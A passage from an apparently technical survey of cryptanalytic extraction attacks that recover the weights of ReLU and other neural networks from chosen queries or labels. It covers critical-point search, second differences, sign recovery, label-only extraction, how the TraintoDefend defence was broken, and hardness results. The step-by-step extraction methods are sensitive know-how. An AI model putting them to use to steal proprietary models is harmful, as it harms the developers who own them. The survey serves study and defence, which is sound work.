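The student may also have more neurons than the teacher. The extra neurons can be duplicates or have no outgoing weights, so the student can match the teacher exactly at every input and still have different weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses both kinds of neuron to change a network's weights without changing its function. It credits earlier work by Simsek and colleagues and by Martinelli and colleagues with describing all the weight settings that achieve a perfect match when one network learns to replicate another.

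Finally, training normally stops at a small error rather than at zero. As Petersen and colleagues point out, the loss can be very small while the weights are still far from the best ones, and a small error also leads to small training steps. They also show that networks of a fixed size with tanh and many other activations can approach some functions ever more closely without ever computing them, which forces the weights to grow without limit. For example,

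1000·tanh(x + 0.001) − 1000·tanh(x)

is within 0.0004 of the derivative of tanh. Two tanh neurons can't compute that derivative exactly, but larger outgoing weights and a smaller shift bring them closer. If a student with two tanh neurons had this derivative as its target, the size of its weights could depend on when the developer stopped training.

Nearly identical outputs don't show that two models' weights are related. If a developer copied one model's weights and only reordered or rescaled the neurons, the two sets of weights will match exactly once both are put in a canonical form. A distilled student usually won't match its teacher this way, but it could come close if the network is small and the training outputs determine its weights well.

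## Recovering ReLU weights from numerical outputs

A student network in distillation only has to match its teacher's outputs, but someone who can choose the queries can try to recover the teacher's weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) turned the argument from kinks into a procedure for doing this. They treat the network like a cipher whose secret key is the weights, and borrow from differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker compares the outputs for slightly different inputs.

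The attacker works through the hidden layers in order:

1. Search for critical points.
2. At each one, measure how the slope changes and solve for the neuron's signature.
3. Group the points that belong to the same neuron.
4. Work out on which side of its kink each neuron is active.
5. Use the recovered layer to compute the next layer's inputs, and repeat.

The output layer has no activation function, so solving a set of linear equations is enough to find its weights.

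Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the depth and widths of a fully connected ReLU network. They also assume generous access to its numerical outputs, in which the attacker can submit any real numbers as inputs and see the complete output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Finding a critical point

The output of a ReLU network along a straight line through the input space consists of straight pieces. If the output's slope differs between two points on the line, there is at least one kink between them, and the attacker can narrow down the location of one by repeatedly halving the interval.

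The attacker can find a kink faster by extending the linear pieces at the two ends of the interval until they meet. If the interval contains only one kink, it lies at the meeting point, and the network's output there equals the height of that point. If the output differs, the interval contains several kinks, and the attacker splits the interval.

Take the function

s(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)

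and search along the horizontal axis from (−1, 0) to (3, 0). The output is 0 with slope 0 at the first end, and 4 with slope 2 at the second. The two lines meet at x₁ = 1, at height 0. Since s(1, 0) is indeed 0, the point (1, 0) is critical.

### Second differences

The attacker now compares the outputs on either side of the critical point. For a critical point x\*, a direction Δ and a small step ε, the second difference is

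D(Δ) = [s(x\* + εΔ) + s(x\* − εΔ) − 2s(x\*)] / ε

Suppose that x\* is a critical point of a neuron that contributes v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the output, and that the step is too small for any other neuron to switch. The rest of the network is then linear between the two outer points, so its contributions cancel. The neuron's own sum is zero at x\*, εw·Δ on one side and −εw·Δ on the other. ReLU keeps whichever of these is positive, so the neuron contributes vε|w·Δ| in total. Dividing by ε gives

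D(Δ) = v·|w·Δ|

Here are the measurements for s at (1, 0), with a step of 0.1:

| Direction Δ | Output ahead | Output behind | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |

The readings along the axes are 2 and 6, so the sizes of the two weights are in the ratio 1 to 3. The third reading is 2 + 6 = 8, so the weights have the same sign; opposite signs would have given 6 − 2 = 4. The signature is therefore (1, 3). The neuron's sum is zero at (1, 0), so its bias on this scale is −1. The overall factor remains unknown because of the rescaling symmetry.

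In a deeper layer, the attacker can't change the neuron's inputs directly. But an attacker who knows the earlier layers can compute the matrix Γ, which converts a small change in the network's input into a change in the previous layer's outputs. The formula becomes D(Δ) = c·|w·ΓΔ|, where c is the neuron's effect on the output, the second factor in Grillo and Montúfar's formula for the jump. Because c is the same for every direction at a given critical point, it cancels from the ratios. With enough random directions, the attacker can solve for w up to a constant factor.

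### Grouping the points by neuron

The search finds critical points of neurons in any layer but doesn't identify which neuron each point belongs to. All the critical points of a first-layer neuron give the same signature, so Carlini and colleagues look for signatures that recur. They expected points from deeper layers to give inconsistent signatures.

In layers after the first, a single point usually gives only part of a neuron's signature. In the earlier network q, the first layer computes a₁ = ReLU(x₁) and a₂ = ReLU(x₂), and one second-layer neuron is b₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂ − 1). At its critical point (1, −1), the readings are 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. The zero does not determine the weight from a₂, because a₂ is inactive there. At (3, 2), both first-layer neurons are active. The readings are 1 along each axis and 0 along (1, 1), so the weights are equal in size and opposite in sign.

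In a typical network, about half of the previous layer is inactive at any given point, so the attacker has to merge partial signatures. Suppose two points give

(2, −4, ?, 6, ?) and (1, −2, ?, ?, 5)

The entries they share are in the same ratio, 2 to 1, which suggests that both points belong to one neuron. Merging them gives (1, −2, ?, 3, 5). To find the missing entry, the attacker follows the neuron's bent hyperplane until it reaches a region where the third neuron of the previous layer is active.

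### Finding the active side

Like the jumps, second differences don't show on which side of its kink a neuron is active. To find out, the attacker can change the neuron's sum while keeping the other neurons in its layer constant.

Consider again the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

Moving in the direction (1, 2) changes the first neuron's sum but not the second's. The output is −4 at the first neuron's critical point, (1, 0). It rises to 0 at (1.1, 0.2) but stays at −4 at (0.9, −0.2), so (0.9, −0.2) is on the inactive side.

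This doesn't work if a layer has more neurons than there are independent directions in which the attacker can move its inputs. In that case, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs. For each one, they compute the layer's outputs at several critical points of one neuron in the next layer and check whether a single linear equation fits them all. The number of queries stays manageable, but the computing time doubles with each additional neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

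### What the 2020 attack recovered

Small errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They therefore refine each layer before moving on. They use the recovered weights to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, correct each prediction with a short search on the real network, and solve for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

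Their largest network classified handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. Its hidden layer had 100,480 weights and biases. They recovered the network in under an hour with about three million (2²¹·⁵) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003. On a smaller network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, they needed about 66,000 queries, while Rolnick and Kording's algorithm needed about four million.

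Carlini and colleagues' deepest network had only three hidden layers and about 1,100 weights. In slides on the work, they limit the result to small, fully connected networks with a few layers.

They also found that some copies matched the original to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of the inputs, yet they could find no reordering and rescaling that lined up the weights. They suspected that ReLU networks have further symmetries. Later work on hidden symmetries supports that suspicion, but such symmetries may not explain these copies. Their greedy matching algorithm could have missed the right order, and the failure of inverse stability could also explain the mismatch.

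### Recovering signs in polynomial time

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search over sign combinations with three faster methods.

The simplest way to find the signs is to solve a system of linear equations for the whole layer at once. At (1, −1), the gradient of f is (−6, 3), and the only way to write this as a combination of the signatures (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 0·(1, 2) − 3·(2, −1). The zero shows that the first neuron is inactive there, so its sum can't be positive. The sum is −2 with the signature (1, 2) and a bias of −1, but would be 2 with the signs reversed, so the original signs are correct.

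This method needs at least as many independent directions as the layer has neurons, and inactive neurons in earlier layers reduce the number available. In a network with layers of 256 neurons, Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured an average of 127 directions after the first layer, 80 after the second and about 68 from the fourth onwards. They could still use the method on the first two layers because some inputs activate every first-layer neuron.

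For most other layers, the attacker uses a test called the neuron wiggle. From a critical point, the attacker makes the small input change that moves the target neuron's sum the most, then makes the opposite change. The output should change more on the active side, where the neuron contributes, so the attacker guesses that the side with the larger change is the active one. The other neurons can make this guess wrong. Suppose that on the active side the target contributes 3 to the change and the others contribute −1. The total change is then 2 in size on the active side and 1 on the inactive side, so the guess is right. If the others contribute −2, the sizes are 1 and 2, and the guess is wrong. The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote.

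The vote is less reliable in the last hidden layer. Each neuron there has the same effect on the output at every input, so if the effect is weak, the vote fails everywhere. But because the effects are constant, the attacker can instead measure each one once with second differences, then solve linear equations for all the signs together.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested these methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1,249,802 parameters. The vote alone gave the wrong sign for ten of the 2,048 hidden neurons, and it was close for all ten. The linear methods made no mistakes in the first two layers and the last, so using them there left three errors, all in the seventh layer. The researchers expected that using more critical points would correct these. They estimated that a computer with 256 cores could recover all the signs in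 about 32 minutes.

However, they assumed that the signatures were already known. The experiment therefore shows that someone who has the signatures of a network this size can find the signs. They did not extract its 1.2 million parameters from queries alone.

### Extracting deep networks from start to finish

The signature step turned out to be the harder one. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Foerster and colleagues (2024) tried it on a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. They started from the correct weights of the first three layers and, after 36 hours, had recovered only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth.

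Liu and colleagues, who presented their work at Eurocrypt in May 2026, found two reasons for this. The first is that the attacker may have too few independent measurements. Suppose only two first-layer neurons and three second-layer neurons are active near a critical point. The attacker can then move the second layer's outputs in only two independent directions, too few to determine three weights of a third-layer neuron. In a digit classifier with layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique signature.

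The other points still narrow the possible signatures. Liu and colleagues take two such points and look for a signature that fits both. Points from different neurons could share a signature by chance, so the researchers require more shared entries than there are unknowns. For example, if each point leaves one direction undetermined, the two must share at least four entries. This method made at least 90% of the critical points usable.

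The second reason is that an attacker can mistake neurons from deeper layers for neurons of the layer under attack. In q, for example, an attacker working on the first layer might find the critical points (2, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 4), all of which give the signature (1, −1). These points belong to b₁, a second-layer neuron, but they look like points of a first-layer neuron that switches along the line x₁ − x₂ = 1. The line also passes through (0.5, −0.5), where q has no kink because b₁'s hyperplane has bent away from the line.

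Liu and colleagues test about 100 places where each candidate hyperplane should lie, and discard the candidate if it is missing from any of them. Some deeper neurons pass this test, so they also discard small groups of points and groups that match many rejected points. The problem largely disappears in wide networks. In the fourth layer of a network with layers of 256 neurons, only three of 189 groups came from the wrong layer, and each of those had at most four points.

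They find the signs by using the neuron wiggle for neurons whose votes are decisive, then solving linear equations for the rest. On the 256-wide architecture that Canales-Martínez and colleagues used, the wiggle alone made 15 errors and the combined method made none. The table shows which steps each group carried out on its deepest or largest networks.

| Work | Hidden layers | Signatures | Signs |
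|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One of 128 neurons | From queries | From queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight of 256 | Assumed | From queries, with three errors at first |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight of 256 | Assumed | From queries |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight of 16 | From queries, until the attack stalled in layer 7 | From queries, up to layer 6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight of 8 | From queries, with some weights missing | From queries |

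The last row shows the first end-to-end extraction of trained networks this deep. The digit classifier among them has about 6,800 weights, and extracting it took about 300 million queries and just under two hours. The 2020 attack used about one hundredth as many queries on a network with 15 times as many weights.

Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output. More than 90% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so this figure overstates how well they recovered the deeper layers. In layers five to eight, they recovered between 85% and 93%. For about 75% of inputs, the output depended only on weights they had recovered, and on those inputs the copy's relative error was at most 0.00003. The test inputs came from a box extending 1,000 units in each direction from the origin, so the 75% figure could be quite different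 for images of digits.

### Weights that queries miss

The missing weights illustrate the difference between what the method can recover and what the network's behaviour determines. In the digit classifier, Liu and colleagues counted about 100 weights that had no effect on the output anywhere in the box, more than the 64 weights that connect one hidden layer to the next. This happens when the two neurons a weight connects are never active together. Grigsby and colleagues had identified this as a source of hidden symmetry, but they measured random networks, whereas the classifier was trained. The classifier's behaviour within the box leaves these weights partly undetermined, but an investigator can read them from the file.

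Canales-Martínez and colleagues also found dead neurons, which never switch on, in their trained networks. They found always-active neurons only in untrained, randomly initialized networks. Always-active neurons allow the reversals and mixing described earlier, so if other trained networks are similar, those ambiguities may be rarer in practice than the ones from dead neurons.

Other weights do affect the output but can't be found from the neuron's own critical points. With a single input x, let a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and consider the neuron

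ReLU(3a₁ − a₂ + 2)

The neuron's only critical point is x = −1, where a₁ is inactive, so the weight 3 can't be recovered from a second difference there. But when x is greater than 1, the neuron's output is 3x + 2, and the weight can be read from the slope. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. The digit classifier had eight of them, and doubling the number of critical points didn't reduce that count. A different algorithm might recover them, since the function contains the information.

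### Unknown architectures

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. The attacker starts by guessing that a layer has one neuron, tries to continue the extraction, and raises the guess until the results fit.

If the guess is too high, the attacker fills the extra places with false neurons. The next layer doesn't depend on them, so its signatures end in zeros, one for each false neuron.

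The sign test gives a second check on the width. If the width is right, changing one neuron's input while keeping the others fixed leaves the output unchanged on exactly one side. An attacker of f who knew only about the first neuron might step along the horizontal axis from (1, 0), where the output is −4. The output is −3.8 at (1.1, 0) and −3.4 at (0.9, 0). It changes on both sides because the second neuron's input changes too, so the attacker can tell that a neuron is missing.

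The attacker also needs to know when to stop extracting layers. A neuron in the last hidden layer has the same effect on the output at all its critical points, while the effect of a neuron in an earlier layer varies with the neurons in later layers. Shen and colleagues use this difference to recognize the last hidden layer, and they carried out complete extractions on networks both narrower and wider than their inputs. Their experiments support the theorems that a ReLU network's function determines its architecture under suitable conditions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the same problem for convolutional networks.

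### Other activation functions

Carlini and colleagues thought that an activation function without straight pieces would prevent their attack. Some alternatives to ReLU still have a kink, including PReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a learned factor instead of replacing them with zero. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this function, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider range.

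Smooth activation functions, including GELU, have no kinks to find, but attackers can still recover the networks that use them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026), which covers GELU, concludes that neither a smooth activation function nor a secret one is an effective defence against recovery by queries. This doesn't show that a GELU network's weights are unique. The pairs of neurons that bypass the activation can give the network a continuous family of equivalent weights, and an attacker who recovers one member can't tell which member the developer's file contains.

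### Defences

A developer could round the outputs to hide the small differences that the attacker measures. For s, a step of 0.001 from (1, 0) along the horizontal axis changes the output by only 0.002, which disappears if the model returns two decimals. But a step of 1 changes it by 2, and a step of 1 along x₂ changes it by 6, so the attacker can still easily find the ratio. In a larger network, longer steps risk crossing other kinks. Even so, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that Noman and colleagues recovered models with rounded outputs by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

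TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu presented in 2025, changes the training instead. It adds a penalty on the squared difference between the incoming weights of selected pairs of neurons, usually in the first layer. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that similar neurons would switch at nearly the same inputs, so each second difference would mix the contributions of several neurons. Existing attacks failed to extract their protected models within 48 hours.

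Wu and colleagues showed that the attacks had instead failed because the original method grouped neurons' signatures wrongly. They examined about 1.6 million probes around critical points in six protected digit classifiers. With steps of up to about 0.00003, no probe made two first-layer neurons switch together, so the individual signatures could still be measured. But the original attack accepted two signatures as the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weights agreed after rescaling, and different neurons with similar weights often passed this test.

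Wu and colleagues replaced the test with one they call SimBreak. It finds the single factor that best aligns all the weights two signatures share, then requires both the weights and the biases to agree under that factor. Recovery of the first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 0.0000002. They tested only this step and did not extract the complete networks.

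The theory explains why the defence was fragile. Its penalty makes neurons similar but not identical, and only exact duplicates hide how neurons divide their contribution. The use of TraintoDefend is part of a model's training history, and an attacker who recovers the signatures could notice that the neurons point in unusually similar directions. But the penalty also brings the lengths of their incoming weight vectors closer together, which is visible only in the weight file.

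## Label-only recovery and the cost of extraction

A developer can also defend a classifier by returning only the label of the winning class. The attacker then has no numerical outputs to subtract, so cannot measure slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier papers on extraction had named this as a defence. The paper presents the first attack to recover a ReLU network's weights from labels alone.

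### What labels leave open

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by the same positive factor doesn't change its labels, and neither does adding the same function of the input to every score, so the labels don't determine the factor or the function. For example, doubling scores of 5, 2 and 1 and then adding 3 gives 13, 7 and 5, and the first class still has the highest score.

In the digit classifier, the added function can be any weighted sum of the last hidden layer's 64 outputs, plus a constant, because changing the output weights and biases is enough to add it. The 64 weights, the constant and the common factor give 66 free numbers, so labels can depend on at most 109,128 of the classifier's 109,194 independent directions.

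Labels can leave a larger share of a small network open. Suppose the label is the sign of

f(x₁, x₂) = 8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

This function is negative only inside a wedge with a corner at (7/15, 4/15) and edges along the lines 2x₁ − x₂ = 2/3 and 2x₁ + 19x₂ = 6. A wedge is described by four numbers, two for the corner and one for the direction of each edge. But f has nine weights and two rescalings that don't change the function, which leaves seven independent directions. Labels therefore fail to determine three of them.

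The common factor accounts for one. The second neuron's kink can also move, because f is positive on both sides of it. For example, this function has the same sign as f at every input:

8·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 2) + 8

Finally, the first neuron's line can turn about the corner of the wedge, as it does in

ReLU(10x₁ + 35x₂ − 14) − 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

All three functions equal −7 at (1, −1). At (1, 1) they equal 15, 15 and 30. Numerical outputs would distinguish the functions and determine each one's weights up to reordering and rescaling.

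### How bends give signatures

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) showed how to recover weights from the boundary's shape in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. The boundary is flat wherever no neuron switches and bends where it crosses a neuron's bent hyperplane. For example, the corner of f's wedge is where the boundary meets the first neuron's line, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.

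To find a bend, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halves the segment between them to locate a point on the boundary. The attacker then finds a second boundary point nearby and extends the line through the two points until it leaves the boundary, which means that the boundary has bent.

The attacker then measures the direction perpendicular to the boundary on each side of the bend. Starting at the boundary point (1/3, 0) of f, the attacker steps 0.1 along x₁, which leaves the boundary, and then searches along x₂, reaching the boundary again after 0.2. The perpendicular direction is therefore (2, −1), which matches the gradient of f there, (−6, 3), up to a constant factor.

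Because labels don't give the lengths of the gradients, the attacker can't subtract one gradient from the other to get the neuron's weights. From the two directions, the attacker learns only that the weight vector is some combination of them, so a single bend leaves a plane of possible vectors. A second bend of the same neuron is usually enough to find the vector's direction within that plane.

Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights (1, 2, 3), and the perpendicular directions at one of its bends are (1, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 3). Every combination of these has second and third entries in the ratio 2 to 3. At another bend, the directions are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 3), so the first and third entries are in the ratio 1 to 3. Only multiples of (1, 2, 3) satisfy both conditions.

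With three inputs, two such planes always share a line, so bends from different neurons would give a false answer. With hundreds of inputs, planes from different neurons almost always meet only at zero, so the attacker can use the same calculation to tell which bends come from the same neuron. In deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers already recovered to convert the measurements, as in the numerical-output attack.

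A neuron that doesn't shape the decision boundary, like the second neuron of f, can't be recovered from labels alone. Carlini and colleagues consider such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks.

### From exponential to polynomial time

Chen, Dong and colleagues had to guess which side of its kink each neuron is active on. For n hidden neurons in k hidden layers, they estimated the computing time at about n·2^(n² + n + k) steps. With two hidden layers, that is about 17 million steps for four neurons and 5 × 10³⁴ for ten. Their largest experiments, according to Carlini and colleagues, used networks with four hidden neurons.

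Carlini and colleagues replaced the guessing with a measurement. When an input moves to a neuron's active side, the neuron's output changes, which tends to switch neurons in later layers sooner, so the flat pieces of the boundary are usually narrower on that side. The attacker measures the distance in both directions to the next bend caused by a later layer, and takes a vote over many starting points. This made the whole attack polynomial in theory, and they reported extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

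That experiment used more than labels. For trained networks, Carlini and colleagues calculated the perpendicular directions from the weights and read the neurons' states directly, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete label-only extraction, but of an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, and its biases keep each neuron active for about half of the sampled inputs, which makes the signs much easier to find.

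The CIFAR-10 experiment also left out the time it takes to group the bends by neuron. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that grouping 100,000 bends to recover the first layer would take 826,000 hours, or about 94 years. Their method takes just over six hours. It calculates an approximate signature from each bend. In a wide layer, this signature is nearly parallel to the true one, so comparing two bends takes a single multiplication of vectors instead of a large matrix calculation.

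They still used the network's gradients to find those bends. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, they recovered the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third from labels alone.

Chen, Tang and colleagues also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from about 2.1 billion labels. Neurons in a convolutional layer share their weights, so the attacker can combine bends from different neurons. An earlier attack that used numerical outputs needed about 164 million queries to recover the same layers.

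### Neurons that rarely switch

The polynomial bound assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, tested this assumption on trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. For each layer, they found the lowest probability of any neuron being active and the lowest probability of any neuron being inactive. Both fell exponentially with depth.

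They also found that if a neuron is active for a fraction p of inputs, its share of the bends is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p). A neuron that is inactive for one input in a million therefore produces about 1/250,000 as many bends as one that is active for half of the inputs.

An attacker can ignore a neuron that is almost always inactive, because it rarely affects anything. A neuron that is almost always active feeds into every later layer, so leaving it out distorts the signatures there and can stop the attack. Finding an input that makes it inactive may take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. This evidence comes from particular trained networks and doesn't prove a result for all of them, but it shows that polynomial time is not guaranteed.

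An always-active neuron is linear, so Ito and colleagues can use the next layer's bends to recover the neuron's weights in combination with that layer's weights. The result gives the same labels as long as the neuron stays active, but its weights may differ from the originals because different weights can produce the same output when a neuron is always active.

### A complete extraction from labels

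For their 2026 attack, Ito and colleagues developed a way to find signs without further queries. On the active side of a bend, the perpendicular direction includes a contribution from the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up with them more closely there than on the inactive side. In the example with weights (1, 2, 3), the perpendicular direction is (1, 0, 0) on the inactive side, where the cosine of its angle with the weights is 0.27, and (2, 2, 3) on the active side, where the cosine is 0.97.

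A single bend can be misleading because the neuron's contribution may partly cancel those of other neurons. The attack therefore compares the squared cosines over many bends, after correcting for the tendency of trained neurons to point in similar directions. Under idealized assumptions, Ito and colleagues calculate that about 45 bends per neuron are enough.

Ito and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 bends per neuron. It gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five, while the distance measurements of Carlini and colleagues gave the right sign for 337 with the same bends. Ito and colleagues supplied the exact signatures and the weights of earlier layers, so the test covered only sign recovery.

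A further test corrected the four errors. It works because, on the inactive side, the perpendicular direction is a combination of the other active neurons' weights, while on the active side it normally isn't. In the first layer, with 784 inputs and only 127 other neurons, the test can determine a sign from one bend.

For a complete extraction, Ito and colleagues used smaller networks with hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. Deep layers caused a problem that doesn't arise with numerical outputs. Several bends can lie on what is, for a deep layer, a single flat piece of the decision boundary. The attacker may then mistake the direction perpendicular to that piece for a neuron's signature. To avoid this, they discarded a candidate signature if it matched a measured perpendicular direction at nearly all of its bends.

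| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Inputs given the same label by copy and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

These are the first complete label-only extractions of trained deep ReLU networks. The attack recovered every neuron except those that were dead or active for at most 1% of random inputs. The six-layer digit network had three such neurons, the six-layer clothing network had one, and the other two networks had none. Although the four-layer digit network had no such neurons, it had the lowest agreement, perhaps because of numerical errors. All the test inputs were Gaussian noise, so agreement on real images could differ.

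Finding the bends took almost all the queries, about 265,000 per bend. Extracting a six-layer network with 14,090 weights took about 7.5 million queries per weight. At a hundred queries per second, that extraction would take 33 years.

### Practical limits

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reviews query attacks and notes that they usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and that they target relatively small and simple ReLU networks whose layers don't widen. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that these attacks don't apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they study, which are larger and have layers that widen.

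Recent work has relaxed some of the usual requirements. Shen and colleagues do not assume a known architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* addresses convolutional networks. Size remains a barrier, as the query counts above show, and so does limited numerical precision. Between 8 and 16, for example, the 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 1/128, so rounding hides the small differences that the attacks measure.

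Rounding also creates ambiguities that the theorems, which assume exact arithmetic, don't cover. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight in a trained network with the adjacent number in the 16-bit format. Multiplying an input by either number gave the same rounded result for about 25% of inputs on average. If rounding hides the difference at every input, no query can determine which of the two numbers the file contains.

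Their own experiments gave the attacker more than query access, adding simulated, noise-free power measurements that leak information about every intermediate sum. Even 150,000 of these measurements did not recover all the weights of an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier exactly, but 5,000 were enough to build a copy as accurate as the original. An attacker who only wants a working model can therefore stop long before recovering the exact weights that an investigator might want to examine.

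### Determined but infeasible to compute

Even with perfect precision and unlimited queries, some networks would take too much computation to recover. The standard example of this kind of hardness is the pseudorandom function from cryptography. It combines a secret key with an input to produce an output, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from random ones without the key.

Suppose a network computes a pseudorandom function with one output bit, and an attacker knows everything about its weights except a 128-bit key that determines some of them. Each output rules out about half of the remaining keys, so a few hundred outputs almost certainly leave only the right one and therefore determine the weights. An investigator with the network's file can read the weights directly, but the attacker has about 3 × 10³⁸ keys to try, and if the function is secure, no efficient algorithm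 can find the right one.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with real inputs in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022). A pseudorandom function takes only zeros and ones, but an attacker could submit numbers in between and look for kinks in the output. To deal with this, they used a construction from Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021).

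The first part of the network turns each input into 0 or 1 according to its sign. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so this part rises steeply near zero instead. Other neurons force the network's output to zero whenever any input lies on that slope. Everywhere else, the secret part of the network receives only zeros and ones. Its neurons can therefore switch on or off only where the output is zero, so their kinks don't appear in the output, and a query at real inputs gives no more information than a query at the corresponding bits.

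An algorithm that could learn this network from queries could also predict the pseudorandom function, which would contradict its security. The theorem therefore rules out any efficient algorithm that always achieves an average squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs. If an attacker can't approximate the function, recovering the weights is also infeasible.

The theorem shows that some networks are hard to extract, but it doesn't establish this for typical trained networks. Efficient algorithms exist for some shallow networks. According to Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, an algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka learns any ReLU network with one hidden layer from queries in polynomial time. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with two hidden layers, under assumptions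 that exclude special arrangements of the weights. The most explicit form of the hardness proof needs six hidden layers. Closing the gap between these results would probably require knowing how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be, which is a long-standing open question.

Other hardness results concern learners who see random examples but can't choose their queries. They are less relevant to extraction, because an attacker finds kinks by choosing queries.

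| Result | Access | Hidden layers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | Chosen queries | Six | Decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | Chosen queries | Some constant number | Learning with Errors (LWE) |
| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | Random examples | Two | Learning with Rounding (LWR) |
| Daniely and Vardi | Random examples | Three | Local pseudorandom generators |
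| Chen, Gollakota and colleagues | Approximate averages over the data | Two | None |

DDH is the assumption that, for a number g in a suitable group, no efficient algorithm given gᵃ and gᵇ can distinguish gᵃᵇ from a random element. LWE is the assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy linear equations from random numbers, and LWR replaces the noise with rounding. A local pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string in which each bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The result in the last row needs no assumption, but it covers only algorithms that work from averages, such as noisy gradient descent.

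In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. These theorems assume only that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm or, for LWR, none that is even slightly slower than polynomial, so they don't depend on the hypothesis. The new 3-SAT algorithms take 2^o(n) time, which is less than exponential but can still be far more than polynomial. Local generators are the most vulnerable to such algorithms because finding the seed is much like solving SAT, but a faster search for the seed may still take more than polynomial time.

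The lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 come closer, since LWE and LWR are lattice problems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is somewhat slower than polynomial. But the theorems concern ordinary computers and use unstructured versions of LWE and LWR. Even extending the attack to LWR would not refute the weakest assumption that Chen, Gollakota and colleagues need, because they can choose a time limit that grows more slowly than any quasi-polynomial one.

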